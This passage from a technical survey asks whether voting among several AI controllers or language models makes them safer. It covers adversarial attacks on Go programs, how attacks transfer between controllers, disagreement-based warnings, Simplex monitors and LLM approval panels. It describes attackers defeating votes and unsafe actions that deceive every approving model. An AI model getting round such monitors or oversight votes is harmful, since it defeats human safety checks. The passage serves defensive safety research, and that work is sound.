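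In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again, along with two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo learned to resist each new version of the attack. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a different design for processing images, and trained it from games against itself. The table shows how the defended programs did against attackers trained to beat them.

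| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against one attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against another attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

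The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the program searched about 4,000 positions. However, training that attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. Most of the successful attacks used some form of the ring strategy, but the 91% result came from a different attack, in which the program gave away two stones for no reason.

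In these 2024 tests, none of the three defences could withstand a newly trained attacker. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took fairly little computation, and thought that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

The vision transformer result is especially relevant to voting because the transformer differed from KataGo in both network design and training games, yet the original attacker still won 2.5% of games against it with no further training. The researchers suspect that the common cause is learning by self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exposes its mistake about rings.

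### Does an attacker have to fool a majority?

To control the vote of five driving programs, an attacker has to mislead three of them, unless the designer has set a different threshold. How much harder this is than misleading one program depends on how often an attack on one also works on the others.

Suppose an attacker makes an input that misleads one of the five, and that it misleads each of the others independently with probability t. The attack wins the vote if it misleads at least two of those four, which happens with probability

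1 − (1 − t)⁴ − 4t(1 − t)³

The attack succeeds about 5% of the time if t is 10%, 69% if t is 50%, and 99.6% if t is 90%. The vote is therefore a strong protection when t is 10% and almost useless when t is 90%. Even a 5% chance may be enough for an attacker who owns copies of the programs and can test inputs in private, because the chance that at least one of 20 separate attempts works is about two in three.

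An average transfer rate can also be misleading, because attacks may transfer much better in one direction than in the other. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compared controllers trained by different methods, including PPO, TRPO and A2C, for a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. It attacked one controller to find adversarial states, then tried those states on the others. The A2C controller was vulnerable to 98% of the states found against the PPO controller and 97% of those found against the TRPO controller. The PPO controller was vulnerable to only 13% of the states found against the A2C controller.

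These three controllers had different training methods, but the A2C controller shared almost all of the PPO controller's weaknesses, so it would add little protection to a group that already contained the PPO controller. If all three formed a group, an attacker who studied the PPO controller would find states that nearly always defeated two of them. An attacker who studied the A2C controller might conclude instead that the group was well protected.

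If most controllers fail on the same one input in a million, the vote is still very reliable in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds that input can present it every time. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting its weaknesses. A low failure rate in normal operation, whether for one controller or a group, is therefore poor evidence of safety against an attacker.

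Training the members to have different weaknesses would address the problem, and some evidence suggests this is possible. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker trained against the latest version of KataGo did worse against an earlier version, even though the earlier version was the weaker player, and that an attacker trained against the earlier version did worse against the latest. A different attack, which tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon, eventually won almost every game against the latest version without search but only about 22% against the earlier one. A group containing both versions might resist an attacker that had practised against only one.

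Letting the attacker practise against the whole group would be a harder test. The nine rounds of attack and defence hint at what could happen. Each round produced a version of KataGo trained to resist a different attack, and the final version lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attackers. But the last attacker could beat every version, including the final one, so as voters they would have shared a weakness despite their different training. This evidence is only indirect, because each version was a further-trained copy of the one before, nobody had trained them to have different weaknesses, and they never played as a group.

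Tseng and colleagues also suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. They did not test this, and it is meant to remove weaknesses from one program, not to make several programs fail differently. A test of a group of voters should measure how often an attacker who can practise against the vote itself gets a dangerous action through. Testing with known attacks is not enough, since the defended Go programs lost few or no games to the original attacker.

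## Is disagreement among the voters a useful warning?

A designer can also use the votes to decide when the group should not act. If five driving programs split three to two, the vehicle can switch to a fallback (a simpler trusted controller, a safe stop or a human driver) instead of carrying out the winning action. This helps only if the programs disagree more often when the winning action is wrong.

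### Measuring doubt and setting a threshold

The vote margin is the winning action's lead over the runner-up. Splits of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 have margins of five, three and one. With two actions, the entropy of the votes ranks these splits in the same order, but with more actions the two measures can conflict. A 3–2 split is more doubtful than a 3–1–1 split if judged by its smaller margin (one versus two), but less doubtful if judged by its lower entropy (0.97 versus 1.37 bits).

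The spread of the controllers' value estimates can show uncertainty that isn't visible in the vote count. Suppose five controllers value continuing at 2, 5, 9, 10 and 14, and all value braking at 1. All five vote to continue, but their estimates for continuing have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4.1. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.52.

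The vehicle hands over control whenever the doubt passes a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more wrong decisions but also interrupts more right ones. The table shows 10,000 decisions by five controllers like those in the earlier example, each of which errs 2% of the time in easy states and 80% of the time in the 5% of states that are hard.

| The group acts if | Wrong actions carried out | Wrong decisions handed over | Right decisions handed over |
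| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least three agree | 472 | 0 | 0 |
| At least four agree | 369 | 103 | 61 |
| All five agree | 164 | 308 | 941 |

Requiring unanimity instead of four votes stops another 205 wrong actions but causes 880 more needless handovers, for a total of 941. At ten decisions a second, that is almost one needless handover per second, which no human driver could handle. Even then, about a third of the wrong decisions get through because all five controllers are wrong together. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together less than once in a million decisions.

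Researchers often judge a warning signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen failure than for a randomly chosen success. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

### Lava in gridworlds and CoinRun

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested both combining the choices of a group of controllers and asking for help when the group's members are uncertain. The controllers practised in a limited number of environments, where they could run into a danger and learn from it. They then had one attempt at each new environment, which contained the same kind of danger.

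The simpler environments were five-by-five grids with one goal square and one lava square. The controller gained one point for reaching the goal and lost one for touching the lava, and an attempt ended after 50 steps. Kenton and colleagues counted touching the lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure. In a harder version, the controller uncovered the map as it moved and could see only the three-by-three area around it.

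A single network walked into lava on some new grids, even after training on 1,000 others. Averaging the value estimates of nine networks, each trained separately from different starting weights, significantly reduced these catastrophes. In one example, one of the nine would have stepped into the lava, but acting on the average avoided it. The experiments also included a majority vote of the nine, but the main results are for the average.

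Another method added a classifier that blocked any move it predicted would lead straight into lava. This also reduced catastrophes, but with more than 100 training grids, the method solved fewer new grids than the unprotected network, possibly because the classifier blocked too many safe moves.

Combining controllers did not help much in CoinRun, the running and jumping game from the goal-misgeneralisation study. Kenton and colleagues simplified the game so that lava was the only hazard, and trained five controllers on each of four sets of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. They tried a majority vote, with each controller drawing its vote at random from its own probabilities, and also tried averaging the controllers' outputs before drawing an action. Neither method led to significantly fewer catastrophes than a single controller on average, although both did slightly better with 10 training levels.

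The researchers suspect that timing explains the difference. On the grid, the catastrophe comes one step after the bad move. In CoinRun, the character falls into the lava a few steps after jumping and cannot avoid it once in the air.

They then tested whether the five controllers could at least predict a catastrophe. Each controller estimated its future reward, and the warning score was

U = αμ + βσ

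where μ is the mean of the five estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. On 1,000 new levels, after training on only 10, including σ predicted a catastrophe one step ahead better than the mean alone. The benefit shrank for predictions ten steps ahead, and also when the controllers had trained on more levels.

Disagreement predicted catastrophes best when the character was one step from the lava. That was probably too late for a warning to be useful, since the character was likely to be in the air already. The experiment measured only prediction, and no human took over when the disagreement score was high, so the results do not show how many catastrophes a human could have prevented.

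### Fixed random networks in simulated driving

Networks trained on the same task can agree even in situations that none of them has met. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, used a method designed to preserve disagreement there. Each member k estimates the value of action a in state s as

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β pₖ(s, a)

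Training changes the network fₖ, but the network pₖ, called a random prior function, keeps its random starting weights. The number β sets how strongly pₖ affects the estimate.

Suppose the right value is 10, β is 1, and the fixed networks of two members output 3 and −2. Training moves the outputs of their adjustable networks to 7 and 12, so both members estimate 10. In a state that never came up in training, the adjustable networks have not learned to compensate for the fixed ones, so the two estimates will probably differ.

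Hoel and colleagues trained ten such members to drive a simulated 16-metre truck on a three-lane, one-way highway. In each training episode, one randomly chosen member drove, and each member stored about half of the resulting experience. After training, the truck excluded any action whose coefficient of variation was above 0.02 and took the remaining action with the highest average value. If every action was above that limit, it stayed in its lane and braked hard. The team chose 0.02 because the coefficient had settled at around 0.01 in familiar traffic.

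On the familiar highway, the group had already learned to avoid collisions without the threshold, so the threshold had none to prevent. Other tests used traffic that was missing from training. In one, a vehicle stood still 300 metres ahead while slower traffic blocked the next lane. A single network, trained by a standard method, braked too late and crashed. The group also gave its highest value to keeping its speed, and would have crashed too without the threshold. But as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the truck's 200-metre sensor range, the disagreement passed the threshold and the truck braked. The truck needs about 78 metres to stop from 25 metres per second under hard braking, so the warning came early enough.

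In another test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second, much faster than any car in training. The single network pulled out in front of it and caused a collision. The group also rated changing lanes highest, but that action's coefficient was above 0.025. Staying in the lane and braking gently had a coefficient of about 0.015, so the truck did that until the car had passed. No handover was necessary, because the group was uncertain about only some of its actions. But the margins were small, and a threshold of 0.03 might have allowed the lane change.

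*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) applied the method to crossings with up to four other vehicles. Here, some collisions occurred even in familiar traffic. The coefficient averaged about 0.04 and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of decisions, so the team set the threshold at 0.2. With that threshold, no collisions remained in the test episodes.

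This result is weaker than it sounds. Even if all 100 test episodes had been fresh and free of collisions, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3%, and the team used test episodes of this kind to choose the threshold. The fallback could also brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, twice the limit for the group's ordinary actions, and was exempt from the limit on sudden changes that applied to those actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from stronger braking rather than from the warning. Comparing this setup with the same fallback triggered by a simple distance rule would separate the two effects.

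The researchers then raised the other vehicles' speed from the 8–12 metres per second used in training to as much as 20. The group handed over more often as the speed rose and avoided most of the collisions. In one case at 20 metres per second, both the group and a single network predicted that they would get across in time. The single network crashed, while the group stopped because its networks disagreed.

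The thresholds of 0.02 and 0.2 differ by a factor of ten, so a designer cannot reuse one task's threshold for another. The rewards probably explain part of the difference. The highway controller collected a reward at every step, which produces large average values. At the intersection, success earned only one point and a collision lost one, so the average could be close to zero, and dividing by it would make even a small disagreement look large.

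### Robots that ask for help

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, mostly used two large robot controllers because training ten would be expensive. They fine-tuned one pretrained model twice on the same data in different random orders. These controllers take camera images and a written instruction, and turn random noise into a sequence of movements in ten small steps.

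Two good controllers may produce different movements simply because there are several ways to grasp a bowl. Römer and colleagues therefore gave both networks the same half-finished movement and compared how each would change it. Their score approximates

∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds

where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished movement), and u₁ and u₂ are the changes proposed by the two networks. They proved that, under certain conditions, this equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two controllers' movement probabilities.

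The alarm threshold was based only on successful runs, 20 per task in simulation and 10 on a real robot, so the robot did not have to fail first. Disagreement scored 72% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. The best alternative, which looked for unusual observations, scored 64%. Disagreement raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, which implies that it caught only about 63% of failures.

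On the real robot, using four members instead of two raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78%, but increased the extra time per decision from 89 to 251 milliseconds. With the fastest settings, two separately trained members scored 70%, while one trained member paired with a copy of itself, with random noise added to the copy's weights, scored 68%. A second training run therefore contributed little to this alarm.

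Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, also used disagreement to decide when a simulated robot should ask for help. A stronger controller, trained on more demonstrations, stood in for the human. The team ranked 500 starting situations from ten household tasks and handed the most doubtful ones to the stronger controller. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect hindsight scores 1, disagreement scored 0.48, while a simple count of each task's training demonstrations scored 0.52.

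Disagreement thus mainly indicated which tasks the training had covered. It was much worse at predicting which attempts at a given task would fail, with an AUROC of 0.55. A signal that needs only one controller reached 0.61 in about a quarter of the computing time. It is based on how far the network's internal representation of a scene is from those of its training scenes. Neither signal could have been very accurate, because 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting situation.

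Both signals predicted failures within a task better when the researchers deliberately disturbed the inputs, with an AUROC of 0.75 for disagreement and 0.79 for the single-controller signal. Disagreement detected a blacked-out wrist camera perfectly, but was much weaker (0.62) at detecting a 3-centimetre error in the robot's reported hand position, an error that resembles a sensor stuck at a plausible value.

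A situation can be unfamiliar without being dangerous, and the fallback controller may be no better at handling it. With the wrist camera blacked out, the stronger controller succeeded 50% of the time, while the original never succeeded. But when an obstruction partly hid the target object, the stronger controller's success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the original's, so handing over to it would have made things worse.

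### Agreement across reworded instructions

A designer with only one controller might try to get several votes from it by rewording its instruction. Self-consistency, a common method for language models, draws several answers to the same prompt and keeps the most frequent one. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement across reworded instructions works the same way for robots.

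The experiment used OpenVLA, a robot controller whose training included exactly one instruction for each of ten tasks. Given several proposed actions, the robot carried out the one with the smallest total distance to the others. The table shows the success rates, each measured over 250 attempts.

| Instructions used | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Training instruction, one answer | 85.6% |
| Training instruction, four random answers combined | 86.4% |
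| Training instruction and three rewordings combined | 68.8% |
| One rewording, four random answers combined | 58.0% |
| Three rewordings combined | 53.2% |
| One rewording, one answer | 47.6% |

Adding three rewordings to the training instruction lowered success by 16.8 points. When the robot received only rewordings, as it would from a user who doesn't know the exact training sentence, combining them recovered little of the loss. One researcher judged that about a third of the rewordings changed the task, but the loss was almost as large for the rest.

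Li and colleagues explain this by splitting each answer's error into a bias bₖ, caused by the wording, and random noise εₖ. The expected squared error of an average of K answers is

‖(1/K) Σ bₖ‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖εₖ‖²

Repeated answers to one instruction share the same bias, so averaging them reduces random error but not the bias. Rewording the instruction introduces new biases, so it helps only if those biases are small or cancel out. Here they were large and did not cancel. The answers to several rewordings can therefore agree on an action because the rewordings bias the controller in the same way.

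Further training on reworded instructions removed the loss. A single rewording then changed success by +2.0 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. After the same amount of extra training on the original instructions, a single rewording still lowered success by 32.0 points.

The team also tested disagreement between rewordings as a warning, using a stronger version of the controller in scenes with an extra mug. Disagreement was the only one of four signals that predicted failure from the robot's first decision, but it did so weakly, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Over the first five decisions, a threshold that caught 80% of the failures also raised an alarm in 67.5% of successful attempts. With 51 failures in 500 attempts, there would be about 41 correct alarms and 303 false ones. Of the attempts with an alarm, 12% failed, barely more than the 10% for all attempts.

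Such alarms can look much better when they are scored by the highest disagreement in a whole attempt. Failed attempts run until time is up, while successful ones stop early, so failed attempts have more time to reach a high value. In the original scenes, without the mug, this raised the AUROC from 0.48 over the first five decisions to 0.84 over whole attempts, but the length of the attempt alone gave an AUROC of 1.

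Acting on the warning can also invalidate its threshold. Li and colleagues set a threshold meant to flag 10% of decisions in successful attempts, but it flagged 15.6% in normal operation. When the robot responded to disagreement by checking its camera more often, the threshold flagged 33.3%, because the robot then made more decisions in the situations where its answers disagreed.

### When every voter is confidently wrong

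Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the members make. If all five driving programs brake for crosswalk stripes instead of people, they will vote unanimously to continue towards a pedestrian between parked cars, and the vehicle will not hand over control.

If each of five controllers errs independently with probability θ in a given state, all five are wrong with probability θ⁵. This is 33% when θ is 0.8, 77% when it is 0.95, and 95% when it is 0.99. Disagreement is therefore least likely to provide a warning in the states where the majority is most reliably wrong.

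Random prior functions address only part of this problem. They preserve disagreement where controllers lack experience, but controllers can also share a mistake about situations they have met often. If the reward leaves out cyclists, the controllers may still meet thousands of them in training. Each controller then learns to offset the output of its fixed network in those states, and they all agree that driving on is best.

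### A trigger that does not depend on the votes

The fallback therefore needs its own trigger. The Simplex architecture, originally developed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, provides one. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler controller that can keep the system safe, and a monitor that switches control between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The high-performance controller could be a single network or a voting group.

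*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a set of safe states that the system never leaves once the simpler controller takes over. The monitor has to switch to that controller before the system leaves this set, so it allows a margin for how far the state can change before the next check.

A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 7 metres per second squared has a stopping distance of v²/2a, or 13.8 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle travels another 1.4 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore start braking when a stationary obstacle is at least 15.2 metres away, and earlier if the other controller might accelerate in the meantime. The monitor uses only the speed and the distance, so it brakes even if all five programs vote to continue.

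Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. They combined the angles and speeds of the pendulum and its arm into an instability index. An index below 1 meant the simple controller could still rebalance the pendulum. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the neural network drove it towards instability, the monitor switched to the simple controller, and the pendulum recovered. The network regained control only once the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching between the two controllers.

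Their monitor checked the index every two milliseconds and also checked that the network's commands were arriving on time. It ran in a separate part of the computer from the network, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side would not disable it. A single bad command could still, in principle, push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Preventing this requires predicting the next state, which the team left out because computing time was limited and the problem never occurred in the tests.

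Some tasks have no simple fallback. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the fallback is safe. With this design, neural networks provably prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes proposed unsafe commands.

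Disagreement can still be useful alongside a physical trigger. In the highway study, Hoel and colleagues expected that a real vehicle would probably need a separate safety layer, and suggested that their warning could reduce how often that layer has to act. A vehicle could slow gently when its programs disagree, and brake hard at the physical limit whether or not they disagree.

The physical limit protects only against dangers that its designer has defined and its sensors can measure. If the monitor reads the same muddy camera as the five programs, it will miss the same pedestrian. It also has to allow for people its sensors cannot yet detect. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead. To prevent such a collision, the monitor would have to keep the vehicle below about 40 km/h beside parked cars, even when the road looks empty and every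 program votes to go faster.

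## Does voting work for language-model agents?

A language model that acts through tools, called an agent, can also be a controller. It reads a web page or a program's output, chooses an action such as clicking a button or running a command, and then reads the result. The voters in a group of agents are often repeated samples from one model, because sampling again takes much less compute than training again. Even models from different companies have probably learned from much of the same text.

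Language-model agents can vote on the next action, a whole plan, or a yes-or-no question such as whether to allow another agent's proposed action. Yes-or-no votes are easy to count, but votes on plans are harder because two sensible plans for the same task rarely match word for word, so five voters may produce five plans with one vote each.

### A million steps without an error

The most striking success came from voting on very small steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) presents MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In tests earlier in 2025, leading models that had to write out the whole solution managed five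 or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

MAKER makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model must return the next move and the resulting position. The system keeps sampling replies until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next call.

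The system does not count a reply as a vote if it has the wrong format or runs past 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It discards the reply and samples another. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When the researchers repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, the first two votes on a step were more often both wrong.

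If each vote is right with probability p and every wrong vote goes to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The reason is that swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped sequence.

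When 99% of votes are right, a lead of three votes gives a wrong move about once in 970,000 steps, so the whole puzzle would be solved without errors only 34% of the time. A lead of four reduces wrong moves to one in 96 million, raises the chance of a perfect solution to 99%, and takes about four votes per step. Each vote added to the lead makes errors 99 times rarer, so even a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

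Meyerson and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and had it vote on each move until one answer led by three votes. If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect solution, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Voting on longer stretches of moves would not have worked, because a model that gets 99% of moves right would get 1,000 in a row right about once in 23,000 attempts, so hardly any two attempts would agree.

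Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers knew beforehand how to divide the task into small steps. The strategy in the prompt determined every move, so each step had exactly one right answer, and a program could compare the answers. The researchers also knew all the right moves, which let them measure the error rate on a sample of steps before choosing k.

The method also requires the model to be more likely to give the right answer than any single wrong answer. All the votes come from the same model, so repeated sampling only identifies its most likely answer.

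The errors looked independent on most steps. The model ran twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps and got no step wrong both times. But a few steps in the full puzzle were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

Other puzzles contain steps where the model's most likely answer is wrong. *LEAD* (2026) compares Towers of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, in which two sets of checkers must swap sides by sliding and jumping. On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step. On larger versions of Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors at most steps but erred more than half the time at a few. GPT-5.2 had similar hard steps. The samples repeated the same mistakes at these steps, so voting failed there however many votes the system drew.

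If 60% of the votes at one step go to the same wrong move, voting until one move leads by four votes selects the right move only 16% of the time. The agent will then solve at most 16% of the puzzles, even if it makes no other mistake. The hard steps often differed between models, so votes from a second model might help where more votes from the first would not.

Voting on actions is even less reliable on websites, where a step may have several acceptable actions. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on gpt-oss-120b. At each step they sampled several actions, used another model call to group equivalent ones, and carried out the action with the most votes. The benchmarks were WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks of about 8 to 12 steps, and Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites, averaging 17 steps.

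| Actions sampled per step | Success on WebArena-Lite | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

Voting helped a little on the shorter tasks and hurt performance on the longer ones. Lee and colleagues think the votes on long tasks were probably split between actions that meant the same thing but were worded differently, which suggests that the grouping missed some equivalent actions. On Online-Mind2Web, success fell each time the number of samples rose, though these figures come from single runs. Success also did not rise steadily with the number of samples in another test, where the agent wrote a plan before acting and the team sampled several plans as well as several actions.

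The team had more success with an arbiter, an extra call in which the model reads the sampled actions and picks one. With five actions per step, a single arbiter raised the success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%, but added only 0.4 points on WebArena-Lite. The arbiter sometimes rejected a correct action that appeared in nearly all the samples. The team therefore used it only when the votes were split, which gave better results than plain voting.

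### Asking the same model again

Much more evidence exists on judgements than on actions. In Li and Hai's study of approval thresholds, 28 language models judged whether evidence supports a claim, whether a mathematical solution is right, whether a program works, and whether an answer is true or a popular misconception. Each model judged every item once at temperature zero, a setting that gives its most likely answer, and three times at temperature 0.7, which adds randomness. The models cast 174,384 votes.

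Repeated samples from one model made almost identical errors. The correlation between their hidden scores had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a majority vote among three samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001. Models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, had a lower but still high correlation of about 0.6. Under the bell-curve model, a majority vote among a very large group of voters with that correlation, each right 90% of the time, would be wrong 4.9% of the time.

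MAKER also resampled a single model, and the method worked, probably because its task produced a different kind of error. On Towers of Hanoi, the model's most likely move was almost always right, and its errors were occasional slips that another sample would not repeat. A model that mistakes a popular misconception for fact will usually do so again in the next sample, so correcting the error requires a voter that doesn't share the misconception.

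Changing the number of approvals required reduced these models' loss by up to 16%, more than resampling did. About four fifths of that gain came from accounting only for the loss from each type of error, so a designer who can't measure the correlations can still get most of it.

### Nine judges, two votes

Developers often use panels of language models to judge the output of other models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. A panel of five was already equivalent to almost two independent votes.

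Unanimous decisions were much less reliable than they appeared. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, though some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. On RewardBench, where the judges pick the better of two replies and the right choice is fixed in advance, they were worth 2.0.

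Two other studies compared larger groups of models with the best model in each. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images, weighting each model's vote by its accuracy.

| Task | Voters | Best single model | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
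| Kohli: relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli: the same task with other texts (SNLI) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Kohli: choosing the better explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Kohli: choosing the better reply (RewardBench) | 9 | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Manrique and colleagues: Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Bugaud: questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 17 | 86.3% | 86.7% |
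| Bugaud: questions that combine several facts about an image (GQA) | 17 | 64.3% | 64.0% |

The vote lost to the best model in five of the seven tests and was barely ahead in the other two. It still did better than a typical member. On Colombian law, the average score was 75% and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. Finding the best model also requires questions with known answers, which a developer may not have. These results resemble those for trained controllers, where voting often improved on the average member but less often on the best.

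When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gives no way to tell which model that is. Adding voters also cannot supply missing information, and some of the hardest questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or on a court ruling more recent than the models' training data.

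More elaborate ways of counting votes helped little. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating each judge's typical mistakes. The methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. When the judges wrote out their reasoning before answering, the panel's effective size fell slightly, from 2.2 votes to 1.9.

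### Choosing voters that differ

One way to reduce shared errors is to choose models that make different ones. Turkmen and colleagues tried this with 12 models that judged whether answers to medical questions were correct. Correlations between hidden scores were about 0.7 to 0.8 for models in the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for models in different families. The five most accurate models, mostly from OpenAI, had an error rate of 17.0% as a group. A selection method that balanced accuracy against shared errors chose five strong models from several families, and their error rate as a group was 16.3%.

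The gain over a single model was just as small. In one run, the most accurate model alone had an error rate of 16.9%, and adding four more models lowered this by roughly half a percentage point. A method that put more weight on variety chose much weaker models, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

Giving each model family one vote prevents a large family from dominating. In the image tests by Bugaud, five of the 17 models belonged to one family, and on 1.5% to 6.5% of questions the best model was right but the others outvoted it. Voting by family produced the right answer on about a fifth to a quarter of these questions. But the rule also gives weak families the same influence as strong ones. One version raised accuracy by 0.5 points on questions about photographs and lowered it by 0.6 points on questions about text in images, where the largest family was especially good.

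Model families also don't reliably predict which models make the same errors. In each of the three most similar pairs on Kohli's panel, the two models came from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an error correlation of 0.60. Developers therefore have to measure which models fail together on their particular task.

Giving one model several different prompts is cheaper than using several models. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this approach on 50 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. A model made eight attempts at each problem, and a vote weighted by the model's confidence chose the final answer. With the same prompt for every attempt, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with scores from 34 to 42. With three mixtures of prompts, which told the model to try small cases first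 or work backwards on some attempts, it solved 40, 40 and 38. These scores are well within the normal variation between runs, so the test shows no benefit and no clear harm from varied prompts.

Nitarach argues that varied prompts could not help because the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated, but the calculation does not support this. It estimates a separate correlation for each problem that some attempts solve and others don't. The formula simplifies to −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of attempts, whatever the model answered, so eight attempts always give −0.143. Detecting shared errors requires comparing the attempts across many problems.

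The choice of model mattered more than the prompts. A smaller model solved an average of 31.0 problems with eight attempts at each. When it made 32 attempts within the same time limit, it solved 26, because each attempt had less time. An agent that must act by a deadline faces the same trade-off between the number of votes and the quality of each one.

### From judgements to actions

Models chose actions only in the puzzle and website tests. In the other voting tests, they gave judgements or final answers to separate questions. The results of these other tests apply most directly when language models vote on whether to allow an action, because that is also a judgement.

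Li and Hai point out that when language models vote on whether to approve an action, a unanimous "yes" can be weaker evidence of safety than a divided one if the models share more errors about bad proposals than about good ones. Suppose five models each approve a safe action 80% of the time, independently. Suppose also that one unsafe action in ten deceives all five, and that each model independently approves the other unsafe actions 20% of the time. If half of all proposed actions are unsafe, 23% of the actions with five approvals will be unsafe, but only 1.4% of those with exactly four. The difference arises because a single objection rules out the unsafe actions that deceive all five models.

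The judgement results are a weaker guide to voting on the next action. Test questions are usually hard enough to separate good models from poor ones, whereas many steps of a real task are easy. Tests with separate questions also don't measure how one action affects later steps. An agent may be able to correct a bad action at the next step, or its mistake may lead to a state in which every voter does worse.

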